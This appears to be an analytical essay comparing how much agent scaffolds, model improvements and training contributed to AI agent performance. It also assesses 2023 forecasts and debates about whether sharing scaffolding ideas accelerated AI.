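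Triframe divides the work among separate calls to the model that advise, propose and judge, much like a small team of agents. METR built it for o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, but considers it suited to reasoning models in general. In preliminary measurements on the same tasks, GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in ReAct, while Claude Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct.

Like METR's 2024 study, this test measures only what more engineering adds to a working agent.

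### Three models in three scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro

A much larger grid supports METR's finding. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired a set of software problems and ran three open models on all 642 of them in three scaffolds. In mini-SWE-agent, the model has only a command line, and the scaffold stops any command that runs for more than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode have no such limit and add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table gives the share of problems solved, with the number solved from a hard subset of 51 in brackets:

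| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

For the two stronger models, the only statistically significant difference between scaffolds was Kimi K3's 1.7-point gap between Pi and OpenCode. Inkling varied more, solving 11 fewer of the hard problems in Pi than in OpenCode.

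Dan and colleagues also divided the variation in whether an attempt succeeded by source. Differences between problems accounted for 31.7%, differences between models for 2.65%, differences between scaffolds for 0.29%, and the interaction of models and scaffolds for 0.36%. None of these explained the remaining 65%, which includes luck. The models' share is about nine times the scaffolds', but these shares come from squared differences, so a model's typical effect was about three times a scaffold's.

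The scores are also so close to 100% that percentage points understate the scaffold's effect. Moving Kimi K3 from Pi to OpenCode cut its failures from about 26 to 15 and multiplied its odds of success by 1.8. The same move multiplied Inkling's odds by 2.1. Replacing Inkling with Kimi K3 multiplied the odds by about four in every scaffold. The model still mattered more, but the scaffold's effect wasn't negligible.

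Part of this effect came from a software incompatibility, not the agents' reasoning. Pi and OpenCode gave the agent one version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, but grading used another. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its own version and the grading program crashed. This accounted for five of Kimi K3's failures in Pi and two in OpenCode.

The scaffold had a larger effect on how much computation the agents used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved problem in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. But GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every scaffold, so the effect depended on the model. Some useful behaviors did not depend on the scaffold. Dan and colleagues compared runs of similar length in the same scaffold and programming language, and found that agents that tested their code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success for all three models.

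### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Gundlach and colleagues reached a different conclusion using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of agents on several benchmarks. They looked at 18 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. The leaderboard typically runs a model in a general-purpose scaffold and in one made for the benchmark. In the general-purpose scaffold, the model takes every action, including searching the web, by writing Python code.

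The biggest differences were in cost. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code, one scaffold could reach the same accuracy as another for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that AI progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, which would make the best change of scaffold worth about two years of progress. But they found the hundredfold difference by comparing the best results available at each price, and these may come from different models. It is also the extreme case, and it doesn't mean a scaffold can make an agent as accurate as models two years newer.

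On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, the specialist scaffold made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, the set of questions for general assistants, the specialist scaffold improved some models and made others worse.

To compare scaffolds with models across all the benchmarks, Gundlach and colleagues used regression, a method of fitting an equation to data:

1. They converted every accuracy score to log-odds.
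2. They predicted these values from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost. This explained 51.9% of the variation, after an adjustment for the number of terms in the equation.
3. They added a term for each model and recorded how much more variation the equation explained.
4. They went back to the equation in step 2, added a term for each scaffold instead, and recorded the same thing.

The scaffold terms explained more of the variation than the model terms did. When Gundlach and colleagues put both into one equation, the result was similar whichever they added first.

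Because the equation already includes cost, the result shows which factor better explains accuracy at a given price. Stronger models often cost more to run, so the cost term probably captures some of the benefit of a better model. The result therefore doesn't directly show which factor matters more to a developer who wants the most capable agent and can afford it.

The equation may also favour scaffolds because most of them appear on only one benchmark. The term for such a scaffold can reflect how well it works on that particular benchmark. Each model has a single term for all benchmarks, so the equation can't account for a model being unusually good at, say, browsing the web.

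The data also contain few direct comparisons. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark on this leaderboard. Their version of the data has 24 models on the small version of SWE-bench Verified but 26 pairs of a model and a scaffold, so at most two models ran in both scaffolds. Only one model ran in both on USACO, a set of programming-contest problems.

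Most comparisons use the same general-purpose scaffold as the baseline. If that scaffold suits agents badly, every specialist scaffold will look good by comparison. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this and say the data can't show how much scaffolds improved over time. Their finding therefore concerns differences among recent agents and does not establish what caused the progress since 2023.

### Rankings that change with the scaffold

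The same data give a stronger reason to be careful about ranking models, because the order can change with the scaffold. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two models have only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order when both move to the other scaffold. On CORE-Bench Hard, models that did well in one scaffold tended to do worse than others in Claude Code. Rankings on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, hardly changed.

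Hardy and colleagues calculated how reliable such rankings are, on a scale from 0 (the ranking is all noise) to 1 (it would stay the same with new tasks and scaffolds). Rankings of complete agents scored 0.935 to 0.994, depending on the benchmark, while rankings of the underlying models scored 0.148 to 0.841. We can therefore be fairly confident that a higher-ranked agent is better than a lower-ranked one, but we often can't be confident that its model is better.

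More tasks can't solve this. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking would approach

*V*ₘ / (*V*ₘ + *V*ₘₛ / *n*)

where *V*ₘ is the variance due to models, *V*ₘₛ is the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds better, and *n* is the number of scaffolds. Suppose the two variances are equal. With two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or about 0.67, while with ten it can reach 0.91. On the benchmarks Hardy and colleagues examined, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10.

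*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites research by Ndzomga on 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which the agents' rankings stayed stable even though changing the scaffold made their exact scores harder to predict. This result and the findings of unstable rankings can both be right, because rankings are easier to preserve when the models differ a lot in ability.

Changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without changing its score. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on CORE-Bench in each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. These figures imply that it solved 26 tasks in both scaffolds, six in only the first and six in only the second, so it solved 38 of the 39 in at least one scaffold.

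The same paper suggests that one reason is that some scaffolds led the agent to repair the original research code, while others more often led it to write a replacement. On tasks where agents had tried both, repairs succeeded 96% of the time and rewrites 68%. Agents repaired the code 82% of the time in Codex, compared with 49% in the scaffold made for the benchmark.

*ReCreate* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a single model tested on software issues in five scaffolds. The model solved 147 issues in the best scaffold, 184 in at least one, and only 52 in all five. The paper treats the extra 37 issues as ability that the best scaffold failed to draw out. But a model's outputs are partly random, so five attempts in the same scaffold would also solve more issues than one. Without a comparison with repeated attempts in one scaffold, we can't tell how many of the 37 needed a different scaffold.

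### Wide differences in small or uneven samples

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds scaffold effects almost as large as model effects on the SWE-bench leaderboard. Scores typically ranged over 15.6 percentage points when the same model appeared in several scaffolds, and over 12 points when several models appeared in the same scaffold. Repeat submissions with the same model and scaffold typically differed by 5.4 points, so part of the 15.6-point range may not come from the scaffold's design.

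The paper also fitted an equation that gives each entry's score as the sum of a model effect and a scaffold effect. Model effects spanned 47.9 points and scaffold effects spanned 37.6. The equation's almost perfect fit proves little, because it has 16 adjustable numbers for only 20 combinations. Skilled teams may also have chosen better models and built better scaffolds, and the paper doesn't claim that the effects are causal.

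*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* ran a more controlled test on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Three models each ran in four scaffolds, with the same 15 retail tasks and the same simulated customer:

| Model | Best scaffold | Worst scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 40.0% |

Changing the scaffold moved each model's score by 20 to 27 points, while the three models' best scores were within 7 points of each other. A version of ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models, so the result is probably not just luck. But each score comes from one attempt at 15 tasks, so 27 points is only four tasks, and the exact sizes of the differences mean little. METR's ReAct scaffold had good results, so scaffolds called ReAct can perform very differently.

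### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The most striking recent difference comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how few actions the agent needs compared with people, not just on how many games it solves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives September 2026 scores for two scaffolds. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses the Standard harness to compare all models under the same conditions. This harness lets the model keep notes throughout a game, but the model has to decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between actions, and when a session gets long it uses compaction, which replaces older material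 with a shorter version.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost, rounded | Provider Adapter cost, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
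| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. At maximum effort, changing the harness added 36 points and reduced the cost by about a third. With reasoning set to "none", it added 61.5 points. On the games the model solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains how the original harness held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, so the model lost track of what it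 had already tried.

OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction turned on. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra later showed a large difference in the same direction.

OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and summaries, and uses both in its products. The Standard harness therefore took away something the models had learned to rely on. This is another case of a model doing better in the kind of scaffold its developer trained it for. The Standard score is still valid, since ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions by writing down whatever it needs to remember. GPT-6 Astra wrote compact notes in a shorthand it invented for the games, but they were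 a poor substitute for the full memory system.

Comparing models across the two harnesses can badly exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness, a gap of 92 points. When both models used the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra led by 55 points. That is still more than the 36 points that the Provider Adapter added to GPT-6 Astra's score at maximum effort.

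Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, reports an even larger gap for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It claims the model scored 99.95% in its scaffold, against an official score of 30.16%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the company is reporting on its own product and the two scores may come from different sets of games.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different periods. METR's estimates for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 cover models released almost three years apart, while most of the larger scaffold effects were measured on models from roughly the same period.

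We can compare scaffolds with better models by converting a scaffold's effect into time. METR estimated in January 2026 that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024. The 1.5-fold difference between Vivaria and Inspect for GPT-4o is about 0.6 doublings, which would equal 52 to 77 days of progress at those rates. A scaffold that doubled the time horizon would equal three to four months of progress. That doubling could decide which of two competing products is better, but it would explain only a small part of the growth since GPT-4, which is roughly 6.5 doublings.

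The conversion leaves out the large early gain from putting a model in a loop at all. METR's GPT-4 agent already had a loop, so that gain isn't part of the 91-fold growth.

The studies also measured different things. METR gave its agents large token budgets and counted successes, so a scaffold that reached the same answer with half the computation scored no higher. Gundlach and colleagues counted lower cost as an improvement. Both findings can be true of one model. Kimi K3's accuracy changed by less than two points between scaffolds, while its token use changed by a factor of two. Inefficiency can still limit what an agent achieves on a small budget, because the agent will run out of money or time before it finishes.

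How the scaffolds handled memory probably explains why the difference was so much larger on ARC-AGI-3 than on SWE-Bench Pro. A long game can produce more text than the model can process at once, so the scaffold determines which information the model keeps. Dan and colleagues gave their three models context windows of a million tokens, enough to hold a very long session. If nothing important has to be left out, two scaffolds can manage memory differently and still give the model nearly the same information.

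The GPT-6 Astra scores with reasoning set to "none" fit this explanation. If that setting prevents private reasoning, there was little reasoning to preserve, so most of the 61.5-point gain must have come from how the harness handled the rest of the record. But for GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding its reasoning after each action would have hurt its performance even in a short game. OpenAI didn't publish separate scores for the two settings, and the studies differ in models and tasks, so the evidence doesn't show how much of the difference comes from long sessions alone.

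## Whether the 2023 fears about sharing scaffolding ideas were warranted

We can now compare most of the 2023 forecasts with measurements. Several forecasts were vague, so a reasonable person could dispute some of these verdicts.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Scaffolds will dramatically raise a model's effective intelligence (Herd) | Right about putting a model in a loop, mostly wrong about further engineering |
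| The internet will be full of agents by about April 2024 (Herd) | Wrong |
| GPT-4 in the right scaffold is enough for roughly human-level intelligence (a commenter, over 50%) | Almost certainly wrong |
| Better scaffolding leads to general intelligence (Fowler, 5–25%) | Open, and hard to settle |
| Individuals and small businesses will contribute substantially (Herd and Fowler) | Right, but only for scaffolds |
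| Reticence can delay agents by a month or two (a LessWrong participant) | No direct test exists |
| Developers will find the general ideas independently (Christiano) | Right |
| Engineering for products will matter more than those ideas (Christiano) | Right about later scaffolds, but training mattered more than either |
| A day of acceleration now slows later progress by half a day (Christiano) | No sign of it, but no clean test |
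| The advantage of written reasoning and tools will grow (Christiano) | Right, mainly because of training |
| Dividing tasks among separate processes helps about as much as chain of thought (Christiano, 50%) | Probably wrong |
| End-to-end training improves agents only marginally (Christiano) | Wrong |
| Models trained end to end still work in steps people can follow (Christiano) | Mostly right so far |
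| End-to-end training greatly improves agents, and a simple scaffold is enough (Habryka) | Mostly right |
| Reasoning moves inside the model, and written reasoning becomes less faithful (Habryka) | Undecided |

The bet on GPT-4 was the boldest of these. METR estimated GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes. The best scaffold from 2024 and 2025 got GPT-4o, a later model, to 38.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Nobody can rule out an undiscovered scaffold that would do far better, but developers have had more than three years to look for one, and anyone who found it could have sold human-level work at GPT-4's prices.

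Fowler's forecast is harder to score because he didn't say which model would be inside the scaffold. If he meant a model from 2023, the forecast fails for the same reasons as the bet on GPT-4. If any future model counts, it can hardly fail, since people can call any program around the successful model a scaffold. The measurements better fit a more modest claim by a commenter on his post, who thought that scaffolding alone was unlikely to be enough, but that general AI would probably include some scaffolding and benefit significantly from it.

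Herd was right that a scaffold could make a large difference. Replacing retrieval with a loop multiplied GPT-4's odds of repairing a software issue by 10. He also expected extra parts, such as a step that checks the agent's work, to strengthen each other, but the models of 2023 were often bad at correcting their own reasoning. METR's more elaborate scaffolds multiplied GPT-4's odds of success by only about 1.4.

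Christiano had offered to bet that written reasoning and tools would become more valuable. They did, although special prompts for reasoning became less useful because developers trained models to reason without them. A commenter later supported the prediction with results showing that the gap between immediate answers and written reasoning was widening and that tools helped larger models more.

Christiano's forecast about divided tasks did less well. Claude Code can hand work to separate agents, but METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 did no better with it than with a plain loop. GPT-5 did seem to benefit from a scaffold that separates proposing from judging, though nothing suggests a gain as large as the 39 points that chain of thought gave PaLM on school math problems. Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event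 happens, 0 if it doesn't). Christiano's 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way, so we can learn little about his judgement from it.

### Christiano's and Habryka's forecasts about training

Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would add less than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had. For comparison, all of OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4, including RLHF, multiplied the odds of success by about 8 in METR's tests.

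Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, post-training accounts for the whole difference between these models' scores in mini-SWE-agent. By this rough estimate, post-training beyond what GPT-4o already had multiplied GPT-4o's odds of success by about 5 in o3 and about 7 in GPT-5.

That is far from marginal, but the estimate is uncertain. Kourabi and Patel are outside analysts, and OpenAI keeps most details of its models secret. The later models may also have learned from newer data, and METR's tests used different tasks. Together AI's open experiment is better documented. Its reinforcement learning multiplied the odds by 2.4, using far less computation than a leading company has available.

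Christiano had some reason to expect less. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model gains up to 16 bits of information from each token early in pretraining and about 3 bits by the end, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for a whole attempt, even if the attempt is 2,000 tokens long. Pretraining on that much text would provide about 6,000 bits at the lower rate. Reinforcement learning probably worked anyway because the models could already do most of the necessary steps, so training mainly had to make successful behavior more frequent.

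The change was also less abrupt than Habryka's side of the argument might suggest. According to Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale*, reinforcement learning and reasoning models probably made progress somewhat faster than usual in 2025, but not by enough to be a massive break in the trend. The post counts perhaps two such breaks in about 20 years: large-scale deep learning and, less certainly, the scaling up of generative pretraining. Training can have mattered much more than scaffolds, as Habryka expected, without changing the overall pace of AI progress very much.

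Christiano was more accurate about what trained agents would do. He had predicted readable work, and reinforcement learning, which he had underrated, produced much of it. Much of the benefit of this training seems to come from letting models make good use of longer chains of thought, with smaller gains for answers of a fixed length. For example, o3 wrote a slow but trustworthy program to check a fast one, as people also do.

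Habryka still defended his forecast after the Chinese company DeepSeek released reasoning models. Someone told him that events had largely falsified it, because language models could not reliably combine even two facts without writing down the intermediate step. He answered that a model forced to begin its answer immediately still gets most difficult questions right, so it needs visible reasoning only for problems at the edge of its ability. He also said that DeepSeek's chains of thought already contained strange things, and he offered to bet that many more would appear.

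Benchmark scores can't settle this disagreement, because a correct answer doesn't show whether the model followed the reasoning it wrote, found the answer some other way, or remembered it. Christiano agreed in 2023 that written reasoning would become less faithful for questions of a fixed difficulty, so the disagreement is about the hardest questions. None of the measurements described here tests faithfulness on those questions.

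The way developers trained agents also affects Christiano's case for safety. In the comments on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he proposed improving performance by writing out reasoning and dividing up tasks, then training the model to reproduce the result. He preferred to reward each action according to an overseer's judgement of it, whatever its consequences. Developers did train models on what scaffolds produced, but DeepSWE's reward depended only on whether the final code passed its tests. Even if a step such an agent takes is readable, an overseer might not have approved it, and Christiano's argument for the safety of agents relied largely on that approval.

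### Herd's later assessments

By mid-2024, neither companies nor open-source programmers had produced the useful agents Herd had been expecting for more than a year. He concluded that agents were either harder to build or less useful than they had first seemed. He pointed out that he had never predicted general intelligence from GPT-4, and had thought GPT-5 or GPT-6 with a scaffold was more likely to become very useful and very dangerous.

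Herd reviewed his first post again around the end of 2024. He said that progress had been a bit slower than he expected, and gave these reasons:

- **Written reasoning worked less well than he had expected.** People seldom write down every step of their thinking, so ordinary training text doesn't teach the skill well. Models needed special training, such as OpenAI gave o1.
- **Agents had trouble reading web pages.** The underlying code of modern pages is messy, and developers spent time working around failures until models could look at the page as an image.
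- **Developers were more enthusiastic about better models than better agents.** Herd thought that this was changing and that agents would now improve faster.

The first two explanations concern weaknesses in the models, which better models largely fixed. Herd's account therefore supports the view that models were the main bottleneck, though he still expected agents built from language models to be the first dangerous general AI. The explanation about web pages is the most doubtful. Another participant in the 2024 discussion objected that language models write web code easily and that most of the important content on a page is text. Herd replied that he was relying on someone who had tried to build useful agents.

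In 2024 he also suggested a way to test whether the models had been the problem. If GPT-4 had been just short of the necessary ability and reliability, agents should work much better with GPT-5. If not, they should keep failing. METR later estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, about 60 times GPT-4's, which fits the idea that GPT-4 had been just short. But GPT-5 also did well in mini-SWE-agent, so the estimate doesn't show that it needed the elaborate scaffolds he had in mind.

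Herd's attitude to secrecy had changed even more than his forecast. He feared that if developers trained planning into the model through reinforcement learning, many of the safety advantages of readable agents would disappear, so he was considering whether safety researchers should help make scaffolds work. The person he was talking to would have needed much more confidence in the safety of such agents to support this, and thought extra time before general AI was more clearly valuable.

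### How often people had the same idea

Silence could work only if few other people were likely to have the idea. The dates suggest that many were.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2015 and 2016 | Christiano describes systems much like later language-model agents, including the use of written reasoning and divided tasks |
| Before GPT-3's training | People at OpenAI discuss chain of thought |
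| Mid-2020 | Several people discover chain of thought independently within two months of GPT-3's release |
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues publish chain-of-thought prompting |
| About September 2022 | Fowler is reading about written reasoning and early scaffolds |
| October 2022 | ReAct and the toolkit LangChain appear |
| Around the end of March 2023 | Auto-GPT and BabyAGI appear within days of each other |
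| April 2023 | Researchers publish a simulated town whose inhabitants are simple agents |

The entry for 2015 and 2016 relies on Christiano's own reading of his old posts, given in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. The simulated town, whose agents formed plans and carried them out over several simulated days, is a good example of parallel work. *On AutoGPT*, written while Auto-GPT was the most popular project on GitHub, mentions that the paper on the town came out that same week. A project like that takes much longer than a week, so the town's developers had probably started before Auto-GPT became famous.

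These cases were not all independent. Each programmer could read earlier papers, and ARC Evals' description of its GPT-4 tests inspired Auto-GPT's creator. OpenAI published that description in mid-March 2023, and Auto-GPT appeared about two weeks later, so a group concerned about safety did influence the best-known scaffold of the year. But BabyAGI appeared almost as quickly, and LangChain had come out months earlier. Without ARC Evals' description, other people would probably have built a similar scaffold within weeks.

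Fowler had been reading about written reasoning and scaffolds for months when he saw a diagram of BabyAGI. He thought the approach might lead to very powerful systems and wished nobody had thought of it. Herd and others had said little publicly for the same reason, but Herd later called it "totally unreasonable" to hope that such an obvious idea would stay undiscovered.

### How much delay silence could have achieved

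A simple model shows how the number of potential discoverers limits the effect of silence. Suppose that *n* teams could find and publish an idea, each would take a year on average, and their chance of success stays constant over time. If they work independently, the average wait for the first discovery is

365 / *n* days

With ten teams, the wait is about 37 days. If one stays silent, the wait grows by four days to 41, and if five do, it grows by more than a month to 73. With only two teams, one team's silence delays discovery by half a year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why keeping quiet can be useful for an obscure idea and nearly useless for an obvious one.

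The participant who guessed that reticence had delayed agents by a month or two was therefore assuming that a fairly large share of the people who had the idea kept it to themselves. METR found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. If the guess is right and the whole trend was delayed by 30 to 60 days, the time horizon on any given date was about 15% to 27% shorter than it would have been without the delay. That is less than the change METR saw when it ran GPT-4o in a different evaluation system.

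Even this estimate is probably too high, because companies would have kept training models while scaffolding ideas went unshared. Once someone published an idea, developers could have used it immediately with the models available by then, and would have made up most of the lost time.

Christiano had a more general reason for doubting large effects. Progress in AI depends on many things, including hardware, funding, trained researchers and commercial demand. He noticed that people thought new ideas, media attention, popular products and the training of new researchers each sped up progress enormously. Together, these effects would explain far more than 100% of the variation in the pace of progress, so most must be smaller than people feared.

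Withholding ideas from public forums would have been even less likely to delay the most important improvement, o1 and its successors. OpenAI developed those models internally and already had the ideas behind them.

### Where the fears were partly right

Early scaffolds did badly largely because the models made too many mistakes. If an agent completes each step with probability *q*, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is *q* to the power *n*. An agent that fails 5% of steps finishes a 50-step task about 8% of the time. If a better model cuts the failure rate to 0.05%, the agent finishes about 98% of the time in the same scaffold. Real agents can sometimes notice and correct a mistake, but the calculation shows how a better model can make a seemingly useless scaffold valuable without any change to its code.

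The people who kept quiet about scaffolding ideas in 2023 were right that a loop with tools would be a lasting part of capable agents. The basic design goes back to ReAct in 2022, and METR's scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 was very similar to its scaffold for GPT-4. Auto-GPT's poor results in 2023 were weak evidence against their view.

Public scaffolds also helped people train better models, though Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that understanding agents built from readable steps would have "at best marginal relevance" for systems trained end to end. If he was right, developers who switched to end-to-end training would have gained little from public work on scaffolds.

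Training on transcripts from the open-source scaffold OpenHands also raised the Nebius model's score in Claude Code by 19 points, so much of what the model learned remained useful outside OpenHands.

Reinforcement learning also needs a program that can run thousands of attempts and check the results, and open-source projects have supplied such programs. How much this helped OpenAI or Anthropic is unclear, since both can build their own scaffolds and generate their own transcripts. It probably helped smaller developers more, since they would otherwise have had to build everything themselves.

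One commenter had noticed the connection between agents and training data. He thought "scaffolding" was the wrong metaphor, because a sequence of actions, observations and rewards is just more text for a model to learn from. He wrote that if he ran Google, he would have every part of the company package such sequences for training its Gemini models. A reader of Christiano's post had concluded that sharing methods for training base models was bad but sharing scaffolding and prompting methods was fine. The Nebius case weakens that distinction, because a published scaffold can become part of a training method.

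Scaffolds can also make dangerous abilities cheaper, even when they don't raise the best possible score. Gundlach and colleagues found that one scaffold reached the same accuracy as another for about a hundredth of the price. Lower prices let more people use an ability, which was part of Herd's and Fowler's worry about individual developers. People have since misused agent tools, including to attack computer systems.

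Scaffolds could become more important again. Zhang (2026), in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, argues that the language models people use in the near future will be what we now call scaffolds. He accepts that focusing on the neural network was a good bet after 2017, when researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If his prediction is right, the record from 2023 to 2025 will be a poor guide to the value of future scaffold ideas. The large effect of memory on GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores gives his view some support, although OpenAI had trained its models to use that kind of memory.

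### What openness gave evaluators

Evaluators also needed good scaffolds to avoid underestimating the models. An evaluator with only the retrieval scaffold, for example, would have concluded that GPT-4 could hardly repair software, although it solved more than a quarter of the SWE-bench Lite problems with the CodeR scaffold.

Publication also let people discover that some scaffolds were less impressive than they looked. Because the designs were public, Kapoor and colleagues could test elaborate coding agents against simple retries, and METR could run Auto-GPT and find that it did worse than a basic loop. If the developers had published only their scores, outsiders would have found it harder to correct exaggerated fears or hopes.

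Some researchers remained cautious long after Auto-GPT. One who was planning a test of language models was willing to use ordinary worked examples and fine-tuning, but not to spend much effort improving a scaffold, in case this revealed a significant boost. The test might therefore have missed abilities that a more determined user could draw out, which is a serious defect in an evaluation meant to warn people about dangerous abilities.

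One person argued that publishing a benchmark, or the news that a model did well on it, probably accelerated AI more than publishing a simple scaffold did. He gave the example of an agent from the company Sakana AI that attempted scientific research from start to finish. He thought the agent's exact scaffold mattered less than the widespread knowledge that language models could do some of this work. If he is right, people who withheld their scaffold designs but published impressive results still released the information that accelerated AI more.

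A commenter on Christiano's post raised a related concern, that companies might compete for the best score on ARC Evals' tests. He suggested publishing only the highest score for each task, without naming the model. ARC Evals pointed out that it reported how many agents completed each task, which had a similar effect. Competition over scores did become common elsewhere, as the 212 results on SWE-bench's leaderboards show. But leaderboards also showed how strongly results depended on the model, which was useful for predicting what the next model could do.

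### Christiano's overhang argument

In arguing for openness, Christiano also guessed that a day of acceleration through better agents would slow later progress by half a day. METR's estimated doubling time is shorter when measured from 2024 than from 2023, so overall progress seems to have sped up rather than slowed down. This doesn't refute the guess, because companies were also spending more on training, and progress might have sped up even more if the easy improvements to scaffolds had still been available.

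Christiano's argument depended on there being easy improvements that nobody had yet made, and GPT-4's large gain from SWE-agent shows that there were. Later scaffold engineering mostly produced smaller gains, as we would expect if developers had already made the easiest improvements.

The argument also depends on later progress becoming harder once those improvements have been used up. Christiano gave the hypothetical example of humanity training GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million. He thought this would have reduced risk, because going further would have required prohibitive spending or much more research. He was less sure about acceleration in 2023 and thought its expected effect was negative by then.

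Scaffolds fit this pattern only partly. When simple changes to scaffolds began to help less, developers trained models to act as agents. Earlier scaffolds had given them formats, transcripts and environments for this training. Early scaffolding work may therefore have made the next stage easier, as one of Christiano's readers had warned. This is a reason to think the later slowdown was less than half a day for each day gained, but nobody has measured it.

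His worry about a sudden jump still has some merit. If nobody had put a language model in a loop until 2025, a model with GPT-5's reasoning ability would have gained tools, files and a command line all at once. The jump might have been smaller than it sounds, because nobody would have trained the model to use them, but society would have had little warning. Instead, evaluators could follow agents as they progressed from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of several hours.

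Another argument for tolerating Auto-GPT has held up poorly. A participant in the 2023 discussion speculated that if agents used enough tokens, OpenAI might earn so much from GPT-4 that it would hesitate to train a successor, though he admitted the idea was too convoluted to act on. OpenAI went on to release o1, o3 and GPT-5. Christiano had expected success with agents to increase investment in AI generally, and a company that can sell more work from an agent has an obvious reason to build a better model for it.

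### What people could have known in 2023

Caution about scaffolds was easier to defend in April 2023 than it is in hindsight. GPT-4 was only weeks old, and nobody knew how much unused ability it had. Chain-of-thought prompting had more than tripled PaLM's score on school math problems by changing only the prompt, so it was reasonable to think another simple idea might produce a similar jump. Developers who declined to submit code to Auto-GPT gave up almost nothing, and the harm they were trying to avoid could have been very large.

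It was less reasonable to expect the general idea of an agent loop to stay hidden, because ReAct and LangChain had been public for about six months and anyone who followed the research could have found them. Someone with a specific improvement that nobody else was likely to think of had a better reason to keep quiet.

Christiano's forecasts also deserve some leniency, because in 2023 there was no public example of reinforcement learning producing a language model like o1. But the ReAct paper had already reported that a little training on transcripts could improve an agent more than using a much larger model, and he gave too little weight to the possibility that scaffolds would contribute to training.

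Staying quiet also had drawbacks that people recognised at the time. It had kept Herd from thinking through the consequences for safety, and he said that Auto-GPT had blindsided almost everyone working on the problem, including him. ARC Evals published its main results but withheld the details, which was easier to justify because it gave outsiders some warning without requiring the group to decide immediately that full publication was safe.

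Public discussion of scaffolds did not become a major cause of capable agents, contrary to the 2023 fears. After the first agent loops, the largest gains came from training by companies that already knew the basic ideas. The outcome could have been different if an unpublished idea had been much better than anything the companies had, and people deciding in 2023 whether to share their ideas could not rule that out.

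One reader of Christiano's post suggested a sensible way to handle that uncertainty. He was content for researchers to keep sharing their analyses, but thought they should be prepared to reconsider if one led to a large improvement over the best existing systems. A policy like this would have allowed most of the 2023 discussion, including descriptions of agents that mostly failed, while still letting researchers withhold a design that worked much better.
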